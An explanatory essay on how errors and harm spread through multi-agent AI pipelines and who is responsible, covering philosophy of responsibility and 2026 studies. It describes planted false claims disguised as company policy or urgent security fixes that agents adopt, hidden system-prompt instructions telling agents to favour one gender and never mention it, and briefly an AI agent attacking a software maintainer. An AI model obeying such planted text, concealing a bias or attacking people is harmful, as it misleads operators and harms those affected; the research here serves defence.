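# Harm that continues in multi-agent AI pipelines without a human behind it, and who is held responsible

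## How harm can continue after the human has left, and what responsibility means

A multi-agent AI pipeline connects two or more AI systems so that the output of one becomes the input of another. One system might search the web and take notes, another turn the notes into a report, and another email the report to customers. These systems are usually agents, which are AI models that use tools such as files, email or program code to act over many steps. Because agents read what other agents write, an error, a bias or a harmful aim can pass between them, and can keep passing after the person who started the work has stopped watching. It is often unclear what keeps such harm going and who should be held responsible for it.

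Any pipeline involves several parties. The developer is the firm that trains the model an agent runs on. The operator (called the "owner" in some studies) is the person or firm that sets an agent running and can change or stop it. Lawyers call an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work the deployer, which is often the same firm as the operator. The originator is the person whose instruction, data or error first put the harmful content into the pipeline, and who may be an outsider. Suppose a shop runs a customer-service agent on a model it rents, and a customer types in a false claim, which the agent records as fact. The shop is the operator and deployer, the firm that trained the model is the developer, and the customer is the originator.

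The phrase "without a human originator" has at least three meanings that are easily confused. Harm is unintended when no human wanted it, even if people were watching throughout. It is unattended when the human has stopped intervening, even if that person started it with a malicious instruction. It is unidentifiable when nobody can find the human, though one may well exist and may have planned every detail. In 2026 an AI agent attacked a software maintainer while its operator was absent. The operator's absence makes that harm unattended, but it doesn't show whether anybody intended it.

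### Two sellers and a book about flies

A much older case, which involved no AI model, shows how harm can happen when nobody intends it and nobody is watching. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) described how a member of his biology laboratory looked on Amazon for a spare copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, a classic that had gone out of print. Fifteen used copies started at $35.54. The two new copies started at $1,730,045.91, plus $3.99 shipping.

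Eisen first took this for a joke, but the two sellers, "profnath" and "bordeebook", had more than 8,000 and 125,000 customer ratings from the past year. The next day both prices were close to $2.8 million. By following the page, Eisen worked out the rules. Once a day profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later bordeebook's program set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. A full round therefore multiplied bordeebook's price by

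0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684,

and after n rounds the price was the starting price times 1.2684ⁿ. Nobody recorded where the climb began. If it began at $100, the number of rounds needed to reach the peak is ln(236,987) ÷ ln(1.2684), or about 52, which at a round a day is seven and a half weeks.

| Rounds completed | bordeebook's price |
|---|---|
| 0 | $100 |
| 10 | $1,078 |
| 20 | $11,600 |
| 30 | $125,000 |
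| 40 | $1.35 million |
| 52 | $23.4 million |

The formula fits the prices Eisen reported. Eight more rounds at the same factor take one of them, $3,536,675.57, almost exactly to the peak of $23,698,655.93. Judging by the table, the sellers may have been slow to act because the price would have looked merely steep for a rare book for the first ten days or so.

Neither seller wanted this. Profnath's rule makes sense for a seller who has a copy and wants to be the cheapest by a few cents. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy and relied on its better ratings to attract a buyer at a price that would cover buying the book from someone else. Each rule is harmless alone, and profnath's pushes prices down. Together, they raise prices whenever bordeebook's markup exceeds about 0.17 per cent (a multiplier of 1 ÷ 0.9983), and its markup was 27 per cent. Neither program had what Eisen called a "sanity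 check", such as a ceiling above which it would stop and alert someone.

The price peaked on 18 April 2011. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), profnath noticed. On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97. That is 1.27059 times profnath's price, so bordeebook's rule was still running unchanged. If profnath had corrected the price but left its own rule in place, the climb would have started again and passed the old peak about 51 rounds later.

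Nobody intended the spiral, and for weeks nobody was watching it. Both sellers could still be identified, because they traded under names that Amazon could trace. The spiral hardly counts as harm (Eisen reports no buyer), but the same mechanism would work when the stakes are higher.

### When a disturbance grows and when it dies out

The outcome in the Amazon case depended on whether the two factors multiplied to more than 1. Any disturbance grows with each round if the product is above 1 and shrinks towards nothing if it is below 1. The size of the initial error has little effect on which happens. With a starting price of $1,000 instead of $100, the two programs would have reached the same prices about ten days sooner.

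The same threshold governs how far content spreads among agents. Here the quantity to watch is the reproduction number, a term from the study of epidemics, which in this setting means the average number of further agents to which one affected agent passes the content. Call it R. If R is 2, one affected agent leads on average to two more, then four, and after ten such steps to 1,024 new ones. If R is below 1, the expected total, counting the original agent, is

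1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − R).

That comes to 2 agents when R is 0.5 and to 10 when R is 0.9. A defence therefore only has to block enough transmissions to bring R below 1, although an R just under 1 still allows fairly long outbreaks.

R is an average, and it can mislead. Even with an R of 2, content can die out early if the first agent happens to pass it to nobody. Growth also slows once few unaffected agents are left. In a chain where every agent hands its work to exactly one successor, R is 1 as long as each agent copies the content faithfully, so an error reaches the last agent intact but doesn't multiply.

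It also helps to distinguish how far content spreads from how strong it becomes. In the Amazon loop, the price grew while the number of affected sellers stayed at two. If a thousand agents copy a false sentence word for word, it spreads widely but becomes no more false. Propagation means the passing of harmful content from one AI system to another. Persistence means that harmful behaviour continues after its originator has stopped intervening, which can happen inside a single agent that never communicates with another.

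### Where the content stays

A process can persist from one round to the next only if something stores its state. On Amazon, the public listing stored the prices. Neither program needed any memory of the previous day, because each could read the other's current price on the page.

AI agents can store text in more places. A message from one agent to another usually lasts the shortest time. It enters the receiving model's context, which is the text available to the model in one session. Wiping the session removes the message, but its effects can continue if the agent has already acted on it or copied it elsewhere. Many agents also write notes to a memory file, which survives the wipe. If an agent reads that file at the start of every run, the file is a standing instruction. Standing instructions are prompts, memory files or scheduled tasks that take effect each time without anyone resending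 them. A harmful line in one behaves like a loop with a factor of exactly 1, because it returns at full strength on every run and can do damage without growing.

The deepest store is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to text. Content gets into the weights through training, for instance when a developer trains one model on text that another model wrote, and wiping sessions or deleting files does not remove it. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) explains why weights are a special case. An engineer can find and correct a faulty rule in an old rule-based program, but a neural network has no list of rules to inspect. Its information is spread across the connections, so people can only infer what is there by feeding in test cases and observing the output.

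An operator who resets an agent and deletes its memory may wrongly believe that the problem is gone. Whether the operator is to blame for what follows depends partly on the kind of responsibility in question.

### What "responsible" can mean

The legal philosopher Herbert Hart illustrated the main senses of "responsibility" with a story about a sea captain, which Karin Boxer quotes in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain had role responsibility for the safety of his passengers and crew, because that duty came with his post. He got drunk every night and was causally responsible for the loss of the ship, meaning that he caused it. He preferred to say that the winter storms were responsible. Weather can be responsible in this causal sense, as people can, and so can a program. In court the captain was legally responsible, or liable, which means he had a duty to compensate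 for the harm or bear a penalty for it. He was also morally responsible for the deaths, meaning that he deserved blame.

People often cause harm without being to blame for it. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), a paper on criminal law, gives the example of a visitor who breaks a Ming vase because a child runs into him and makes him stumble. The visitor is part of the cause but is not to blame. People can also be legally liable without being to blame. Under one English offence, a person who causes polluting matter to enter protected waters is guilty even if they did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that they were doing so. The law allows such convictions, though the paper describes them as unjust.

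*Legal and Moral Responsibility* also separates being answerable for something from being liable for it. A driver who has hit a neighbour's parked car owes the neighbour an explanation. If the steering failed despite regular servicing, or a small boy ran into the road, the explanation clears the driver of blame. But a driver who leaves without explaining has done something wrong even if the crash was nobody's fault. In the fly book case, then, both sellers were causally responsible through the rules they chose, and each had role responsibility for its own listing. They deserve very little moral blame, and without an injured buyer there is no obvious claim for compensation.

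### The responsibility gap

Matthias argued that some machines leave nobody whom we can fairly hold responsible. This claim is now called the responsibility gap, after the title of his paper. It starts from the premise, which few would dispute, that people are responsible only for what they could control. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and having a real choice among alternatives.

With ordinary machines, Matthias argued, the operating manual determines who had control. The user is at fault if a candle used normally burns down the house, but the manufacturer is at fault if the candle explodes, because no one expects candles to do that. This division fails for a machine that learns while it works. Matthias imagined an office lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in the building and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, badly damaging a business deal.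 The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since delivery, and nobody in the building chose it. Better engineering cannot eliminate such errors, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias added that software agents act out of their maker's sight, so the maker may hear of a fault only long afterwards. Close human supervision is often no remedy, because the machine is too fast or knows more than the supervisor. Since society will not give these machines up, Matthias concluded, it must either blame people unjustly or find a new way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

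Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for *selling* such lifts without a proper warning. He sets this aside as a different point, but it may be the only one that matters to the stranded executive. It also weakens his argument, because a manufacturer that could not control a particular act may still have controlled the decision to release a machine that would act unpredictably.

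The argument may also fit present-day agents only in part. Developers usually fix an agent's weights before release, so the changes that occur while it works are mostly to the text in its context and memory files. A person can read and delete that text, much as Matthias's engineer could correct a rule. His worry still applies to how the model will react to a given line of text, which remains hard to predict. But an operator who never opens the memory file has a form of control and chooses not to use it.

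The most direct reply comes from Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* (2024), which argues that AI produces too much responsibility rather than too little. Kiener focuses on answerability rather than blame. A person is answerable for a harm, even without being at fault, if they caused or contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against that type of harm. Kiener's model case, taken from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver has done nothing wrong, but it would be callous to dismiss the death as bad luck and drive on. The driver owes the family an account, and they may demand it.

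Kiener then replaces the lorry with a self-driving car. Carol wrote software that speeds up when the road looks clear, and it sometimes mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. The car skids and crashes, and neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Carol and Dan are both answerable, and so are the testers, interface designers and regulators who had duties to guard against crashes and who contributed to this one. Answerability does not shrink as more people share it. Kiener worries that, in practice, nobody can call all these people to account, and that picking out a few would be arbitrary.

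One can object that this changes the subject, because Matthias was asking whom we may justly blame, and Kiener's driver is blameless. Kiener replies that once a society has a working practice in which people must explain themselves, and are blamed if the explanation reveals a fault, defenders of the gap need to say what is still missing. That seems right for most accidents. It is less persuasive for severe harm, where victims may want more than an explanation. Kiener also admits that the case for faultless answerability is an inference to the best explanation, not a conclusive proof. The practice also fails when no one can find the operator, who is still answerable in Kiener's sense but cannot be made to explain what happened.

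Other writers accept that responsibility gaps exist but disagree over how much they matter. Friedman surveys their replies in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher argues that some gaps are welcome and that the chance to embrace them is one of the advantages of autonomous machines.

### The problem of many hands

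The situation Kiener describes, in which many people are answerable, has a longer history in the study of government. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson coined "the problem of many hands" for the difficulty of holding any one official responsible for a decision to which many contributed. The difficulty comes from the number of people involved, and it would arise even if every machine were perfectly predictable. A pipeline can easily involve as many people as a ministry, with a developer behind each model and perhaps a different operator for each agent.

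Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, returned to the problem with cases such as the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, which killed 11 workers and released nearly 5 million barrels of oil. Investigators can often find individuals who made specific mistakes, but Thompson argues that even after everyone has received a fair share of blame, the disaster is still larger than the sum of what those people did. Blaming the whole organisation does not help much, because the consequences fall on its members whether or not they were at fault.

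Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think this is premature. In their account, a person is responsible for an outcome if that person chose freely, was a causal factor in the outcome, and had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. An action is a causal factor if it was a necessary part of some set of actions that together were enough to produce the outcome, even if it was not enough alone. Doing otherwise means avoiding being one of the causes of the harm, even if the person could not have prevented it. If two snipers fire at the same victim, neither is excused because the other would have killed him anyway. The same reasoning applies to herders who ruin a shared pasture, the standard example of harm from many small acts. Each could have grazed fewer animals without starving, so every herder whose animals contributed to the ruin is responsible for it.

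By this test, both booksellers are responsible for the $23 million price. The price would not have spiraled without both sellers' pricing rules, and either seller could easily have added a price ceiling.

In harder cases, everyone involved acts properly and the procedure itself goes wrong. Duijf and Van De Putte (2021), in *The problem of no hands*, describe a committee of three that will interview a job candidate only if a majority approves the candidate on each of three criteria: research, teaching and willingness to do administrative work. Each member has doubts about a different criterion, so every criterion passes by two votes to one, and the committee invites someone whom all three members would have turned down on their own. Braham and van Hees answer that all three are responsible because each could have voted no on everything, provided that it is acceptable to vote against one's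 honest opinion. Duijf and Van De Putte prove that this argument holds for the committee but fails for some other decision rules, under which a bad outcome can leave no individual responsible even when insincere voting is allowed. A pipeline in which separate agents each check one criterion has much the same structure, and each operator could truthfully report that its own agent did its job.

A more basic limit on Braham and van Hees's result is its assumption of complete information. Their agents know every action open to everyone and the outcome each combination would produce, though not what the others will do. Booksellers could have worked out those outcomes with simple arithmetic. The operator of one agent in a long pipeline usually cannot, and may not know which other agents read its output.

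Thompson's own remedy is for an organisation to name particular people in advance as overseers, with the duty to monitor its structure and to change it or recommend changes. If the structure later fails because they neglected that duty, it is clear whom to blame, however many others contributed to the harm, and no one has to reconstruct who knew what. Thompson notes the irony of addressing a problem of too many people by adding a few more.

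## A false statement passed along a chain of AI agents

To do much for a pipeline of AI agents, Thompson's overseers would need to know where an error is likely to spread and where a check would stop it. The simplest case is a false statement that one agent passes to the next. The receiving agent may repeat the statement or correct it. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also considers a third outcome, in which the receiving agent replaces a correct statement with a wrong one.

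In some experiments, one false sentence reaches every agent, while in others most errors get smaller as agents pass them on. These results seem to conflict partly because the errors come from different sources. Some researchers plant an error and track it, while others record the mistakes that models make unprompted.

### A model of how an error spreads

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how a false statement spreads. It models a pipeline as a directed graph, in which each point is an agent and arrows run from each agent to the agents that read its output. It follows one false statement at a time. An agent has adopted the statement if its output repeats the statement as true or depends on it, but not if the output mentions the statement only to reject it.

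Automated judges can get this last rule wrong. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-scores an experiment in which three agents planned a trip. The original judge had counted an agent's report of a teammate's mistake as a new false statement, which makes an agent that corrects an error look like one that spreads it.

In the model, sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i has adopted the statement by round t. It changes from one round to the next as follows:

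sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − Π(1 − β sⱼ(t))]

δ is the chance that an agent drops the statement in a given round, and β is the chance that a message from one affected agent makes a reader adopt the statement. The product Π runs over every agent j that agent i reads. The first term covers an agent that had already adopted the statement and keeps it. The second covers an agent that had not adopted it but does so from at least one of the messages it reads.

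While few agents are affected, the formula reduces to a simple test. The error grows if

βρ(A) > δ.

The table A records which agents read which, with a 1 in row i and column j if agent i reads agent j, and a 0 otherwise. Its spectral radius, ρ(A), is the factor by which the network's connections multiply exposure to the error each round, once the pattern has settled. The error therefore spreads when agents adopt it faster than they drop it. The ratio of these two rates, βρ(A) ÷ δ, can be interpreted in much the same way as the reproduction number.

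In a line of four agents, each agent reads its immediate neighbours. To find ρ(A), we can give the agents weights of 1, 1.618, 1.618 and 1, then replace each agent's weight with the total weight of the agents it reads. The end agents get 1.618, and the middle agents get 1 + 1.618 = 2.618, which is 1.618 × 1.618. Every weight has grown by a factor of 1.618, so ρ(A) is 1.618. If agents drop the statement half the time (δ = 0.5), it will spread whenever β is above 0.5 ÷ 1.618, or about 0.31.

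Many pipelines run only one way, however. Suppose the second agent reads the first, the third reads the second, the fourth reads the third, and nothing flows back. Exposure now moves down the line and off the end, so ρ(A) is 0 and the test never predicts growth, however high β is. The full formula gives a very different picture. Xie and colleagues fitted β = 0.92 and δ = 0.005 to a one-way chain of five agents. With those values, an error that starts in the first of four agents spreads like this:

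| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.920 | 0 | 0 | 0.479 |
| 2 | 0.990 | 0.989 | 0.846 | 0 | 0.706 |
| 3 | 0.985 | 0.994 | 0.982 | 0.779 | 0.935 |

The test checks for errors that reinforce themselves through a loop. A one-way chain, the simplest pipeline, has no loop, so the test would give an operator no warning about it. Xie and colleagues call the test a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

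The value of 0.92 comes from a test in which agents passed along a meaningless random code word, so it measures how faithfully agents copy text and is weak evidence of how readily they accept a false claim. Fitting the model to false claims in real tasks gave a β of 0.985 for one chain and 0.593 for another.

### One planted error in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues then planted an error in teams of three or four agents, built with six widely used frameworks (software kits for connecting agents). The error was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, and the researchers put it in the first agent's instructions. LangChain and MetaGPT arrange agents in a chain. CrewAI and LangGraph use a star, in which a central manager hands out work and collects the results. AutoGen and CAMEL use a mesh, in which every agent reads the same conversation.

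In five of the frameworks every agent adopted the notice, and in LangChain an average of 89.2% did. Some teams included a reviewer, but this did not reliably stop the spread. Xie and colleagues call this weakness "cascade amplification", although only the number of agents that held the error grew. The result is less surprising given that the notice was in the first agent's instructions, which it was supposed to follow.

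The second weakness is that the outcome depends on where the error starts. In the two star frameworks, an error planted in the manager reached 100% infection. The same error planted in a worker reached only 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph, because it could spread only if the manager adopted it. A manager can therefore filter out errors, which gives its operator more control over them than any worker's operator has.

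The third claimed weakness, "consensus inertia", is that agents resist correction once they agree on an error. When the researchers intervened at the second, fourth or sixth step, 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds of polluted work, respectively, had already built up. This count covers only the period before the correction, so it would rise with delay even if every correction worked perfectly. The figures show that a late correction leaves more to clean up, but they don't show that the agents resisted it.

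A separate test suggests that these teams are harder to mislead than the first results imply. The researchers put a false claim in an ordinary message and checked whether it affected the finished work. A bare claim succeeded in under 12% of runs, except in MetaGPT on mathematics problems, where the figure was 46.7%. But when the researchers presented the claim as company policy, it succeeded in 85–100% of runs in every framework but CrewAI, and when they presented it as an urgent security fix, it succeeded in 77–100%. CrewAI's figures were between 32% and 52%, although it has the same star shape as LangGraph, so a network's shape alone does not determine how often a false claim succeeds. Agents apparently tend to ignore a stray claim but keep one that looks like an instruction from someone in authority.

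In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found similar resilience when they planted factual errors in question-answering teams whose agents were connected in six different ways. Average accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points when only one agent received the error, but by 16 to 27 points when all the agents received it through the shared task text. Teams using the largest model, which was the most accurate before any errors were planted, still lost 21 to 33 points when every agent received the error. Very little of that loss can come from agents misleading one another, since they all started with the same bad information. For an operator, a false line in a file that every agent reads is probably more dangerous than the same line in one agent's message.

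### Checking messages on the way

Xie and colleagues built a software layer to contain the spread. It intercepts every message between agents, breaks the message into single claims, and compares each one with a record of claims it has already confirmed. The layer lets through claims that follow from the record. If a claim contradicts the record, the layer returns the message to the sender with the evidence and a request to rewrite it.

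Many claims do neither. The mode that uses the fewest resources lets these through, labeled as unverified. A middle mode looks up those from influential agents, such as a manager, and a strict mode looks up all of them. The record also stores the source of each claim, so investigators can later trace an error.

Xie and colleagues report that the layer prevented final infection in "at least 89% of runs". That is the average for the least resource-intensive mode, and the strict mode reached 94%. In a related test with no defence, only 2.2% of runs stayed clean. However, the 89% covers nine combinations of framework and attack, and three of those used bare claims, which mostly die out without any defence. The average for the other six is about 86%. The lowest result was 58%, in LangGraph, against a claim presented as company policy.

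Simpler defences did much worse. Asking each agent to review its own messages kept only 32% of runs clean. Two existing guards that block suspicious messages or routes kept 79% and 76% clean, but they produced usable work in just 11% and 16% of runs, and a team that doesn't finish its job can easily avoid spreading an error. Detection without blocking achieved almost nothing. When the paper's own layer detected false claims but let them pass, only 3.1% of runs stayed clean.

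The timing of a check also affects how many errors it catches. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a one-way chain of four agents that extract figures from company filings, calculate changes, write a report and review it. They planted 346 wrong numbers just after the first step. With no checks, 60.7% of the errors reached the final report. A check at the end reduced this to 58.4%, while a check at every handover reduced it to 16.2%. The first handover check caught 75.4% of the errors, and all three together caught 76.9%.

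Early checks work better because the error changes form as it passes from agent to agent. In Singh and Pawar's example, the first agent gives a wrong figure for Boeing's costs. The second turns it into a growth rate of 8.3%, and the third writes a sentence blaming supply-chain disruption. The reviewer has no filings to check that sentence against, so it approves it. By then nobody can check the original figure without undoing the calculation.

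The comparison is a little unfair to the final check, which could flag an error but not correct it, whereas the handover checks passed corrections on. Both kinds of check compared numbers with reference figures, which many operators do not have. In 87 of 266 interventions, a handover check removed a wrong number but the next agent failed to insert the right one, which left a gap in the report.

Without seeing the right answers, the model GPT-4o flagged 72.0% of the planted errors after the first step, but only 50.9% in the final report. An operator who checks only the final report therefore cannot easily claim that the error was impossible to spot.

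### Errors that nobody planted

Planted errors show what can happen to a falsehood once it exists, but the ordinary mistakes that models make may not persist in the same way. An unprompted mistake may have no human originator, which leaves the operators and developers responsible for it.

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, studied such mistakes in 500 chains of two or three agents, on ten subjects from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers. The researchers split every answer into single claims and gave the answer a falsehood score between 0 and 1, which was higher when claims lacked factual support. The average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last in the three-agent chains, and from 0.413 to 0.345 in the two-agent chains.

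They also matched claims between one agent's answer and the next:

| What happened at a handover | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| The next agent corrected the claim | 35.2% |
| It kept a false claim | 21.3% |
| It made a false claim weaker | 19.4% |
| It deleted the claim | 11.4% |
| It made a false claim worse | 7.3% |
| It spoiled or needlessly removed a true claim | 3.8% |
| It changed the claim's meaning | 1.6% |

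Correction was nearly five times as common as amplification. But factual accuracy in the three-agent chains fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, because agents discarded some true material along with the false.

The main runs cannot establish that each extra agent makes an answer more truthful. GPT-5.3's average score across those runs is 0.417564, exactly the average for first agents, and LLaMA-3-70B's average is exactly that for third agents. Evidently GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. The falling score may therefore reflect the choice of models rather than the length of the chain.

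A further test varied the order of the models, which helps separate the effect of seeing earlier answers from the effect of the last model. With GPT-5.3 in last place, the final score was 0.326 or 0.338, well below the 0.418 it averaged in first place, and accuracy stayed at about 0.79. So access to earlier answers seems to help. The last model also matters, since chains ending with LLaMA had the lowest scores, 0.263 and 0.271.

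In the results of Jamshidi and colleagues, falsehood was still falling at three agents, the longest chain they report. We don't know whether it would keep falling in longer chains. The equations they use predict that it can stop falling before it reaches zero, especially if the original question is vague.

These findings are compatible with Singh and Pawar's result that most wrong numbers survived their chain. An agent that reads a false claim about photosynthesis can check it against the original question and a good deal of general knowledge. Singh and Pawar's later agents had only the previous agent's text, and general knowledge would not tell them what Boeing spent. However, *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) examines a single handover and finds that the receiving agent can shift towards the sender's particular wrong answer even when it has enough evidence to correct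 it.

### What "17.2 times" counts

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest figures for error growth. It compared single agents with four kinds of team, in 260 configurations across six sets of tasks, and recorded errors that arose unprompted. Errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in teams of independent agents and 4.4 in teams with a central coordinator.

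The agents in the independent teams work alone and never exchange messages, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. The finding for these teams therefore cannot mean that false statements multiply as agents pass them on.

The 17.2 figure also cannot mean that these teams fail 17.2 times as often as a single agent. The single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks, the independent teams on 63.0% (1.18 times as often), and the centrally coordinated teams on 53.7% (1.01 times as often). Even a team that failed every task would fail only 1.87 times as often as the single agent. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a more general limit. If n agents work on separate parts of a task and their errors are independent, the team can fail at most n times as often as one agent, so a team of three or four can fail at most three or four times as often.

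The larger figures are poor evidence that falsehoods spread. They measure "how much extra computational work arises from inter-agent coordination failures", which Kim and colleagues estimate from the amount of text in the agents' logs. Even on that definition, 17.2 is a strange result for independent teams, whose agents do not coordinate and for which the researchers report a coordination failure rate of zero. The measure also had no statistically significant effect of its own on success once they controlled for other features of the teams.

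The paper has better evidence on how agents correct errors. When agents checked one another, either directly or through a coordinator, factual errors were on average 22.7% less common than with a single agent. The reduction reached 31.4% in financial analysis, where numbers are easier to verify. In teams whose agents worked independently, errors were 4.6% more common. But teams that combined a coordinator with direct messages between agents made numerical errors in 26.4% of cases, compared with 20.9–24.1% for single agents. Kim and colleagues attribute this to rounding errors that passed from agent to agent.

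Two studies cast doubt on the idea that mixing different models protects a team. Jamshidi and colleagues found a falsehood score of 0.371 when one model revised its own answer and 0.272 for their mixed chain, but much of the mixed chain's advantage depended on which model came last. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on a web research task. With a coordinator, the mixed teams succeeded 12.6 percentage points less often than teams made up entirely of the stronger model. Without a coordinator, they succeeded 2.0 points more often, mostly because of the stronger model in the mix. Kim and colleagues measured task success, not falsehood, so mixing might still catch some errors that a uniform team would miss. If the models come from different firms, mixing also adds another developer to the parties who may have to answer for the remaining errors.

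## A biased instruction in a pipeline that makes predictions about people

Checking each claim against a record can catch a wrong figure for Boeing's costs, but it is much less useful against bias, because a biased agent need not state anything false. If an agent gives women but not men the benefit of the doubt in borderline cases, each prediction may look reasonable, and the bias appears only when someone compares many of them.

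*Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, May 2026) measures how much of a planted bias of this kind reaches the final result. The experiment used agents that predict whether students will pass or fail a course, and some of the agents had a hidden instruction to favour one gender.

### Three pipelines for predicting exam results

The student records came from two public datasets, one with 395 records for mathematics and one with 649 for Portuguese. Each record includes the student's gender, earlier grades, absences and study time. The researchers kept a fifth of the records for testing, about 79 students in mathematics and 130 in Portuguese.

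The prediction-only pipeline has a single agent, which estimates each student's probability of failing. The explanation pipeline adds an agent that summarises patterns in the data, including gender differences, for the prediction agent to read. The judge pipeline adds a conventional statistical predictor and a judge agent to these two. If the predictor and the prediction agent agree on whether a student will pass, the pipeline uses the predictor's probability; otherwise, the judge decides.

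Wu and colleagues ran the pipelines on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.6-Plus, using the same model for every agent in a run. They put the hidden instruction in an agent's system prompt, which is text the operator sets up in advance and the model reads before each task. The version favouring women told the agent to lean towards a pass for female students when the evidence was mixed, keep its predictions accurate, and never mention the preference. This contradicted the agents' visible instructions, which required fairness. The judge's visible prompt also prohibited giving gender disproportionate influence.

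### Favor Bias Strength

To measure the effect, Wu and colleagues devised a score called Favor Bias Strength, or FBS. It compares the failure rates that a pipeline predicts with and without the hidden instruction:

FBS = (b₁ − r₁) + (r₂ − b₂)

Group 1 is the favoured gender and group 2 the other. For each group, b is the predicted failure rate without the instruction and r is the rate with it. The first bracket is the favoured group's gain, and the second is the other group's loss.

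Suppose that a pipeline without the instruction predicts failure for 30% of women and 34% of men. With an instruction favouring women, the rates become 18% and 37%. Then

FBS = (0.30 − 0.18) + (0.37 − 0.34) = 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.15.

The gap between men and women grew by 15 percentage points, from 4 to 19. FBS is this change, so it does not measure any unfairness that existed before the instruction. The score can be positive even when the gap shrinks, if the favoured group started with the higher failure rate.

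Some caution is also warranted with small scores, because a few predictions can produce them. If the 79 mathematics students were split about evenly by gender, changing one prediction would move FBS by about 0.025, so a score of 0.05 corresponds to changed predictions for roughly two students.

### Does the whole exceed the sum of its parts?

In the prediction-only pipeline, the instruction favouring women produced an average FBS of 0.246 in mathematics, compared with 0.095 for the instruction favouring men. Scores under the instruction favouring women ranged from 0.088 for GPT-5.4 to 0.387 for Gemini 3. In Portuguese, the instruction favouring men produced the higher score for all five models. Wu and colleagues attribute this reversal to differences in how often each gender passes the two subjects, but two datasets are too few to test that explanation.

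The scores depended heavily on which model was used. Across both subjects, GPT-5.4 scored within 0.05 of zero in 25 of 30 conditions, and its highest score was 0.165.

The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that biasing all the agents together produces more bias than the sum of their separate effects. The main evidence is Gemini 3's result in the judge pipeline. These are the mathematics scores for that pipeline, with the instruction favouring women:

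| Model | Explanation agent only | Prediction agent only | Judge only | Sum of the three | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.001 | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.055 | 0.053 | 0.076 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.103 | 0.077 | 0.008 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.040 | 0.065 | 0.023 | 0.128 | 0.083 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.087 | 0.044 | 0.063 | 0.194 | 0.143 |

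For Gemini 3, the joint effect is almost double the sum of the separate effects. GPT-5.4's joint effect also exceeds the sum, but by less than the paper's margins of error. For the other three models, the joint effect is smaller than the sum. Gemini 3's excess is much smaller in Portuguese, where the separate effects add up to 0.113 and the joint effect is 0.140.

The explanation pipeline also gives the claim little support. With Gemini 3, the effects of biasing each agent alone summed to 0.704, but biasing both had an effect of 0.497. Wu and colleagues acknowledge in the body of the paper that effects in this pipeline are less than additive. With GPT-5.4, biasing both agents had a smaller effect (0.132) than biasing the prediction agent alone (0.165). The general claim in the abstract therefore depends mostly on one model and one dataset.

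Gemini 3's result still has a plausible explanation, which is that the judge can affect only cases where the two predictions differ. Suppose a biased prediction agent changes ten women from fail to pass, while the conventional predictor still expects all ten to fail. An unbiased judge might accept two of the changes. If only the judge is biased, the two predictions might differ for just one woman, so the judge can help only her. The separate effects add up to three students. But if both agents are biased, ten cases reach a judge that is willing to pass them all. Wu and colleagues similarly suggest that biasing every agent sends more disagreements to a compromised judge. An operator who tests each agent separately might therefore find little wrong and miss most of the problem.

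### A predictor that cannot read instructions

The conventional predictor is useful because it has no prompt, so nobody can bias it with a hidden instruction. It combines 100 small decision trees, which it learns from past students' records, and its only input is columns of numbers.

When only the prediction agent was biased in favour of women, the average mathematics score was 0.205 in the explanation pipeline and 0.054 in the judge pipeline, a fall of 74%. The fall was 84% for Gemini 3 but only 30% for Claude. For the other combinations of subject and favoured gender, the average fell by between 63% and 94%. The pipeline's accuracy stayed roughly the same.

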